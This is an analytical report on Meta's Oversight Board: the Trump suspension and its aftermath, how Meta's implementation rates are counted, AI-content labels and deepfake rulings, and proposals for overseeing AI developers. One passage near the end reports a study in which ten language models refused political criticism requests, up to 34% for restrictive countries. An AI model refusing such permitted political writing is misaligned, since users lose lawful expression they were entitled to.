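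Trump received the maximum penalty under a rule that Facebook announced the same day, five months after the conduct it penalized. The board got the clear rule and defined penalty it had asked for, but the company wrote the rule while considering his case. The suspension's length was also convenient. Douek (2021) observed in *Facebook's Responses in the Trump Case Are Better Than a Kick* that two years was substantial but would end before the next presidential election.

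Facebook counted 19 recommendations in the ruling and said it would fully implement 15. It dropped its presumption that whatever politicians say is newsworthy, and published more about how it counts strikes. The board had also asked for an open review of Facebook's part in the false claim that the election was stolen. Facebook labelled this "implementing in part", but pointed to existing work with outside academics and said elected officials should lead any objective review. The board said it was "encouraged" by the response. Douek thought this was too generous, noting that many of the commitments described things Facebook was already doing and that the new penalty rules repeatedly used the word "may".

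Meta announced on 25 January 2023 that it would let Trump back. It had briefed the board's leaders on its process earlier that month and told them the outcome a day ahead. The Oversight Board (2023) said the decision "sat with Meta alone". It welcomed the new safeguards but asked for more detail about the assessment that the risk had fallen. Because the board had insisted in 2021 that Meta take responsibility for the penalty, it was poorly placed to object when the company also decided how the penalty should end.

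Trump regained his accounts in February 2023, subject to the harsher penalties for repeat offenders. Meta lifted these on 12 July 2024, days before the Republican convention, as Dawn's *Meta lifts restrictions on Trump's Facebook and Instagram accounts* (2024) reported. Meta said Americans should be able to hear from presidential nominees "on the same basis". According to The Hill, it also changed the general rule so that it would periodically review whether heightened penalties were still appropriate. Meta had therefore removed the main safeguard to come out of the case about seventeen months after Trump's return, during an election campaign in which it might have mattered.

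Trump had sued the company over the suspension a few months after leaving office. He raised the lawsuit with Zuckerberg over dinner in Florida in November 2024, after winning re-election, and two months of negotiations followed, according to *Meta will pay $25 million to settle Trump lawsuit over its suspension* (Miller and Madhani, 2025). In January 2025 Meta agreed to pay $25 million, including about $22 million for his presidential library. OPB's *Meta agrees to pay Trump $25 million to settle lawsuit* (2025) reported that a company spokesman confirmed the amount.

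A settlement does not prove the suspension was wrong, since companies often pay to end lawsuits they might win. But the board had found the original restriction justified after months of work, and that ruling gave Meta little incentive to defend the restriction once Trump was president again. The payment was nearly as large as the $30 million Meta had added to the Trust in 2024.

### Did the board avoid the hard question?

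Supporters of the ruling can say that the board stopped Zuckerberg from handing off an unpopular decision. Facebook had invented a penalty, and the board made it write a rule, apply it and defend the result in public. If the board had picked the penalty itself, it would have made up a rule after the event, as it had criticised Facebook for doing. The digital-rights group Access Now welcomed the decision to uphold the suspension in *Facebook Oversight Board* (2021). The journalist Mathew Ingram, in *Facebook Oversight Board punts on Donald Trump ban*, pointed out that the board had not simply approved Facebook's actions, as cynics had expected it to.

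Douek (2021), in *It's Not Over. The Oversight Board's Trump Decision Is Just the Start*, wrote on the day of the ruling that the board's job was to constrain Facebook's discretion and that "it pretty comprehensively refused". Courts leave policy to legislatures because voters can punish legislators for bad choices, but a board that defers to Zuckerberg leaves the decision with someone nobody can vote out. She also thought the criticism of the indefinite ban was a little unfair, since Facebook had kept the suspension open partly to wait for the board's ruling.

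She suspected that the members were protecting the board's legitimacy. A Pew poll published that day found Americans almost evenly divided on whether Trump should return to social media, so a final answer either way would have angered millions of people. But Facebook had created the board to decide such cases, and paid its members six-figure sums to do so.

Douek thought Facebook's question about political leaders in general mattered more than Trump's account. The board answered that the same rules should apply to everyone, that political speech deserves strong protection, and that leaders' words can be especially dangerous. It did not say how to weigh these conflicting principles, and it did not discuss any other country's leader. By 2024 Douek saw a habit of avoidance in the board's most difficult cases, which prolonged the arguments it was supposed to settle.

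Her criticism is persuasive, mainly because the board could have left the choice of penalty to Facebook while setting binding conditions for Trump's return. The minority wanted to include minimum criteria in the decision itself, but the majority put its guidance in the recommendations, which Facebook could interpret as it liked. Under the minority's conditions, Meta would have had to consider in 2023 whether Trump had stopped claiming that the election was stolen. Instead, it decided for itself whether the risk to public safety had receded.

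Many activists disliked the ruling for a simpler reason: it might let Trump return. Madihha Ahussain of the civil rights group Muslim Advocates called it "not something to celebrate" in Tech Policy Press' *Civil rights and watchdog groups react to Facebook Oversight Board decision*. The Daily Beast's opinion piece *Facebook's Toothless, Authoritarian 'Oversight Board' Is Downright Trumpy* compared the members to highly paid corporate consultants and complained that people were asking what Zuckerberg would do instead of when Congress would act. The complaint about attention has some merit. Douek, who took the board far more seriously, noticed that its first rulings in January 2021 drew a flurry of coverage, while Facebook's replies a month later drew almost none, although the replies determined whether any policy would change.

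Three months before the ruling, Klonick described the board as "a sort of private Supreme Court" in a New Yorker article, *Inside the Making of Facebook's Supreme Court* (2021). The Trump ruling looks more like that of a court reviewing a government agency, which will often send a badly reasoned decision back for the agency to make again. That can be sensible, but if the agency makes another bad decision, the people affected can usually return to court. When Meta reinstated Trump, his critics had no right to take the case back to the board, and Meta did not refer it again.

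## What Meta does with the board's recommendations, including those on AI content

In 2024 the board issued 65 decisions and made 48 recommendations, some of which could have changed the rules for everyone on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The board and Meta both publish the share of recommendations that Meta accepts, and that share depends heavily on what they count.

### From advice to "complete"

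The board usually attaches its recommendations to a ruling. In recent years it has also stated, for each one, what Meta must publish or hand over before the board will consider it implemented. Meta has 60 days to reply in public. It may promise to follow the advice fully or in part, say that it already does so, offer to assess whether the idea is feasible, or decline. It then reports its progress twice a year. Meta and the board agreed to drop the earlier quarterly reports after 2023.

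Meta's staff give each recommendation a status. The board's data team keeps a separate record and asks Meta for proof, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's December 2025 review of its first five years.

Meta and the board can differ widely on when a recommendation has been carried out, as two recommendations from a 2024 ruling on the slogan "From the River to the Sea" show. Meta had replaced CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers used to track what was spreading on its platforms, with a tool called the Content Library. The board asked Meta to admit former CrowdTangle users within three weeks of their applying. As proof, it wanted a list of those users and their waiting times, showing that at least 75% had waited three weeks or less. In the appendix to its report on late 2025, Meta described a new application portal, declined to share the list on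 privacy grounds and marked the recommendation "complete". The board had also asked for a survey in which at least 75% of users said the Content Library let them do their research. Meta mentioned no survey and marked that recommendation complete too.

Meta usually uses "complete" to mean that it will publish no further updates on a recommendation, not that it has done everything the board asked. Meta had agreed to implement only part of each of the first six recommendations that the appendix lists as complete. In one of these, from the Trump case, the board asked for figures on restricted accounts, pages and profiles by region and country. Meta closed that recommendation after publishing such figures for the European Union in reports required by EU law, though it said it would keep expanding this reporting.

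### What the rates count

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* classes 74% of 317 recommendations as implemented, in progress, or work that Meta says it already does. A table in the same report, accurate to 18 August 2025, shows that Meta had published proof of full implementation for 60 recommendations and of partial implementation for 47, together about a third of the total. Meta reported progress on 89. For another 47, it said it had done the work or already did it, but published no proof. It had declined 46 and had omitted or reframed 26. The table's figures add up to 315, not 317, and the categories included in the 74% make up 77% of the table's total. The board does not explain either difference.

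The number of recommendations with published proof grew by 32 from the previous annual report, and the number of outright refusals hardly changed, but the number that Meta omitted or reframed rose from 16 to 26. Meta can avoid refusing a recommendation by answering an easier version of it.

The board later described the rate less carefully. In December 2025 it wrote that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. In May 2026 co-chair Khaled Mansour wrote in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that Meta had implemented 75% "in full or in part". The August table supports a figure of only 34%, and Meta is unlikely to have carried out the roughly 130 more recommendations needed to reach 75% by December. The board seems to have kept about the same figure as before but dropped the qualifications.

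Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure, but it means less because it includes recommendations that Meta had only agreed to consider. By the end of 2025, Meta had answered 326 recommendations and committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of them.

| Rate | Who counted, and when | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of 326 | Meta, end of 2025 | Advice that Meta agreed to implement or to explore |
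| 75% of "more than 300" | Oversight Board, December 2025 | Advice that the board describes as implemented |
| 74% of 317 | Oversight Board, August 2025 | Implemented, in progress, or work Meta says it already does |
| 34% of 315 | Calculated from the board's August 2025 table | Full or partial implementation with published proof |
| 19% of 315 | Calculated from the same table | Full implementation with published proof |

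Meta's appendix has 89 entries, 21 of them complete and 49 in progress. The appendix covers only recommendations with an update in the second half of 2025 and combines similar ones, so these figures are not an implementation rate.

### Douek's objections

All these rates give equal weight to a new definition in the rules and an overhaul of a review system. Douek's more basic objection is that they measure the board's effect on Meta, not its effect on anyone else. If the board asks for more detailed notices about hate speech violations and Meta sends them, the board can record a success without knowing whether the notices helped users or improved public debate. She thinks the board too readily assumes that longer rules, fuller explanations and more appeals make moderation better, and ignores their drawbacks.

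She concedes that effects on speech are hard to measure and that people disagree about which effects are good. Noah Feldman, who first proposed the board, wanted a counterweight to censorship. The board had done well by that standard as of mid-2023, because it had restored a post in all but three of the cases where it changed the outcome. Someone who thinks Meta leaves too much harmful material up would judge that record differently.

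Douek also finds the board's statistics on how often it "overturned" Meta misleading. In 2022 Meta conceded that it had decided wrongly in 32 of the 50 cases the board had shortlisted. The board still says it overturned Meta in such cases, although by then Meta and the board agree. Douek accepts that finding these mistakes is useful, but compares it to auditing. In 2024, 31 of the board's 65 decisions were summary decisions, which it issues when Meta has already changed its mind.

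### Measured effects

The board has since published more evidence of its effects. One example concerns "marg bar Khamenei", a slogan of the 2022 protests in Iran that can mean either "death to" or "down with" Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then the country's supreme leader. The board said the slogan was political rhetoric, not a threat, and Meta agreed to allow it while the protests continued. Instagram posts containing it then rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. Comparing the same accounts makes this better evidence than a raw count, but use of a protest slogan also rises and falls with the protests.

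The evidence on "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", has a similar weakness. Meta had been removing posts that used it to refer to people on its list of dangerous individuals, and the word led to more removals than any other. After Meta took the board's advice and relaxed the rule, the board's data team found a 19.5% increase in daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. The team compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025. The second period began days after Israel killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah, so people may have used the word more often even without the rule change.

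The effects of procedural changes are easier to trace. In early 2025, Meta began letting people who break a less serious rule for the first time avoid a strike by completing a short educational exercise, an idea that came from the board. Nearly three million people started the exercise in three months and more than 80% finished it, so over two million avoided a strike. The board does not report whether they broke fewer rules afterwards.

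The board's 32 recommendations on cross-check addressed more serious problems, including long delays in reviewing prominent users' rule-breaking posts. Meta reported that for 90% of the tasks in the queue, resolution time fell by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. This is good evidence of a benefit, because the delays had exposed people to harmful posts.

Other figures support Douek. Meta let users explain themselves when appealing against a removal for hate speech, and 80% of those who appealed in February 2024 gave an explanation. The board presents this as a success but does not report how many explanations got a post restored, and Meta had already said that it found little of what users add to their appeals useful.

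Meta has refused some important requests for data that would let outsiders check its work. After Meta wrongly removed American posts about abortion, the board asked it to regularly publish the data it uses to judge how accurately it enforces its rules against threats and incitement. Meta has not done so, so outsiders cannot tell whether the mistakes were isolated. Meta has neither accepted nor rejected some other recommendations, and according to Mansour, it has spent more than two years assessing whether a few of them are feasible.

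### Labels for AI content

In a case about an altered video of President Biden, the board recommended that Meta label AI-made or altered content. The board favoured labels because they give people context without removing speech. Meta began adding them in May 2024. Over 29 days that October, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. They clicked for more information on 6 million (about 2%) of the Facebook items and 13 million (about 4%) of the Instagram items. Meta adopted the advice on a large scale, but these figures don't measure whether the labels stopped anyone from being deceived.

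In 2025 the board issued its first decision on a celebrity endorsement faked with AI, under Meta's rules on fraud and scams. Turner called this "a notable expansion of the Board's remit". But users still cannot appeal to the board about advertisements, and Meta reported removing more than 159 million scam advertisements that year.

On 10 March 2026 the board made seven recommendations in a case about a fabricated video of an attack on Israel, which a user had posted during the war with Iran in June 2025. Meta answered on 8 May, within the deadline. It said it was partly implementing three of them, including work on better detection tools and on information about where a file came from. It said it would assess the feasibility of two more, which were to use its "High Risk" labels more often and more consistently and to explain the penalties for people who fail to disclose AI content. It said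 its existing crisis procedures already covered a sixth, which was to act on dangerous falsehoods without waiting for outside partners to report them. It refused only the seventh, which was to create a separate Community Standard for AI-generated content.

Six of Meta's seven replies could count as favourable, but Meta refused the separate standard, which the board had hoped would bring the other recommendations together. Mansour called the refusal a missed opportunity. He also thought partial implementation was not good enough, because people had seen so many fakes that they were starting to doubt genuine reporting.

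### The deepfake rulings of September 2026

The board returned to the subject on 17 September in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*. In November 2025 a Facebook user had posted a realistic fake video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to welcome refugees even if they committed rape. She and another person reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review. Both appealed, and again no human looked at it. Meta examined the video only when the board took up the case, and concluded that it broke no rules and did not need an AI label.

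The board ordered Meta to remove the video. A majority found that it was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of sexual crimes. A minority thought that it attacked the councillor's supposed opinions, not refugees, and deserved more protection as political speech. Under the misinformation rules, a majority would have left the video up with a "High Risk AI" label. Some members preferred a milder label, and others would have removed the video, partly because Meta applies few AI labels in practice.

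The majority also called Meta's rules on labelling deepfakes inadequate. It wanted Meta to use high-risk labels in more situations, limit the spread of deceptive AI content, punish repeat offenders more heavily and publish data on when it applies labels.

On the same day, the board ordered Meta to remove an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim campaigner. The board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes the video as part of a viral series of similar posts across social media. MediaPost's *Meta Must Do More To Protect Users From Deepfakes, Oversight Board Says* (2026) presents the two rulings as criticism of Meta for failing to protect users, especially refugees and women, from harassment.

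The councillor's case weakens the board's claims about labels. In December 2025 the board had written that its advice led Meta to label billions of items. But Meta's staff examined the councillor video and chose not to label it, although the company had been applying AI labels for eighteen months when the video appeared. The case fits Douek's distinction between carrying out advice and helping people.

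### Advice on automated moderation

One of the board's first cases, in January 2021, involved automated moderation. Instagram's software had removed a post about breast cancer symptoms. Meta restored the post and argued that the board had nothing left to decide, but the board heard the case anyway. It recommended that Meta tell users when software had acted against their posts and let them appeal to a human.

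Meta also built a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, to recognise health content. Over 28 days in 2023, an additional 1,000 posts about breast cancer went to human reviewers instead of being deleted automatically. Douek objected to this kind of evidence because more human review is not necessarily a benefit.

When reviewers decide that an image breaks the rules, Meta can add it to a bank, and software then removes every copy that anyone posts. A 2022 case concerned a Colombian cartoon of police violence that a reviewer had wrongly added. The board advised Meta to recheck banked images when users often won appeals against their removal, and to quickly take out any added by mistake. Meta set up a team to manage the banks and a system that detects spikes in mistaken matches. Advice like this is probably the most useful technical advice the board gives, because correcting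 one entry can prevent thousands of wrongful removals.

Meta has been less willing to explain its classifiers. The board asked what confidence levels lead a classifier to remove a post, send it to a human or leave it alone. Meta added some general information to its website, but the board says Meta has not fully met these requests.

The need for such information is growing. In March 2026 Meta said it was beginning to deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement and would also use AI to measure how much rule-breaking content remains on its platforms. It reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. But people produce hundreds of billions of items in that time, so that could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes. Readers also can't tell from this figure what share of Meta's removals were wrong, which is what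 someone who has lost a post would want to know.

### Chatbots and other companies

The board can review an AI-generated post on Facebook, but users cannot appeal to the board over an answer from Meta's own chatbot. It has instead approached chatbots through research. At the start of 2026, Carozza's *What We’re Working on Next* (2026) said that the board would expand its work for Meta and the wider industry, with a focus on AI and young people. The board is preparing a white paper on chatbots for 13- to 17-year-olds and invited public comments until June in *Governing Chatbots for 13* (Oversight Board, 2026).

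The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July, tested ten large language models, the systems that power chatbots. The models came from six companies, including Meta. Researchers asked them to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about places with permissive speech laws and 34% of those about places with restrictive ones. The researchers sent the requests from an Australian internet address, so the restrictive laws did not apply to them. Even so, Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a protest flyer against the King of Thailand and cited that country's law against insulting the monarchy.

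The board used few prompts and could not determine why the models behaved this way. Training data, deliberate restrictions or other design choices could all have contributed. It advised AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models and to tell users when legal restrictions influence an answer. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* noted that the board has no formal way to influence the companies' policies. Meta must reply to the board's recommendations about moderation, but no one is obliged to reply to this advice.

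The board would like a formal role at other companies. In December 2025, Carozza said in Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* that the board had held "really preliminary" conversations with some of them, and that generative AI had made them more interested. By July 2026, no other company had publicly shown interest.

Quartz (2026) reported that Meta had also not moved forward with the changes to the board's legal documents that work with AI companies would require. Such changes would probably need approval from Meta's top executives, according to *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. This fits poorly with Meta's own statements. In March 2026 Turner praised the board as a potential "industry-wide resource", and Meta has long encouraged it to find other sources of money. According to Platformer, one option in the funding talks was for the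 Trust to break with Meta and create a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

### Should AI developers have such a board?

Several board members have argued for outside oversight of AI developers. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, asked whether those companies would learn the lessons of social media before a disaster or after one. Suzanne Nossel, in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, described the document that Anthropic wrote to guide its AI model Claude as earnest but "deeply alarming", and called for guaranteed rights and oversight. These members know the board's work well, but they have an interest in finding it new clients while Meta cuts its funding.

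Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from Social Media’s Tribulations* argues more generally that international human rights law, on which the board bases its decisions, is equally suitable for content that language models generate. Like social media platforms, language models operate worldwide and need rules that work across borders. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* also treats the board as a "particularly developed model" for reviewing disputed decisions.

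The Living Library, an online digest, carried a competing proposal for AI developers to set up internal courts. These courts would decide how a company's models should interpret ambiguous rules, and their rulings would gradually form a kind of common law. According to the proposal, this is "far better than older attempts like Meta's Oversight Board". Internal courts would lack the independence from the company that Nossel wants, but the proposal addresses a weakness Douek found in the board's work, that its rulings sometimes appear to contradict one another.
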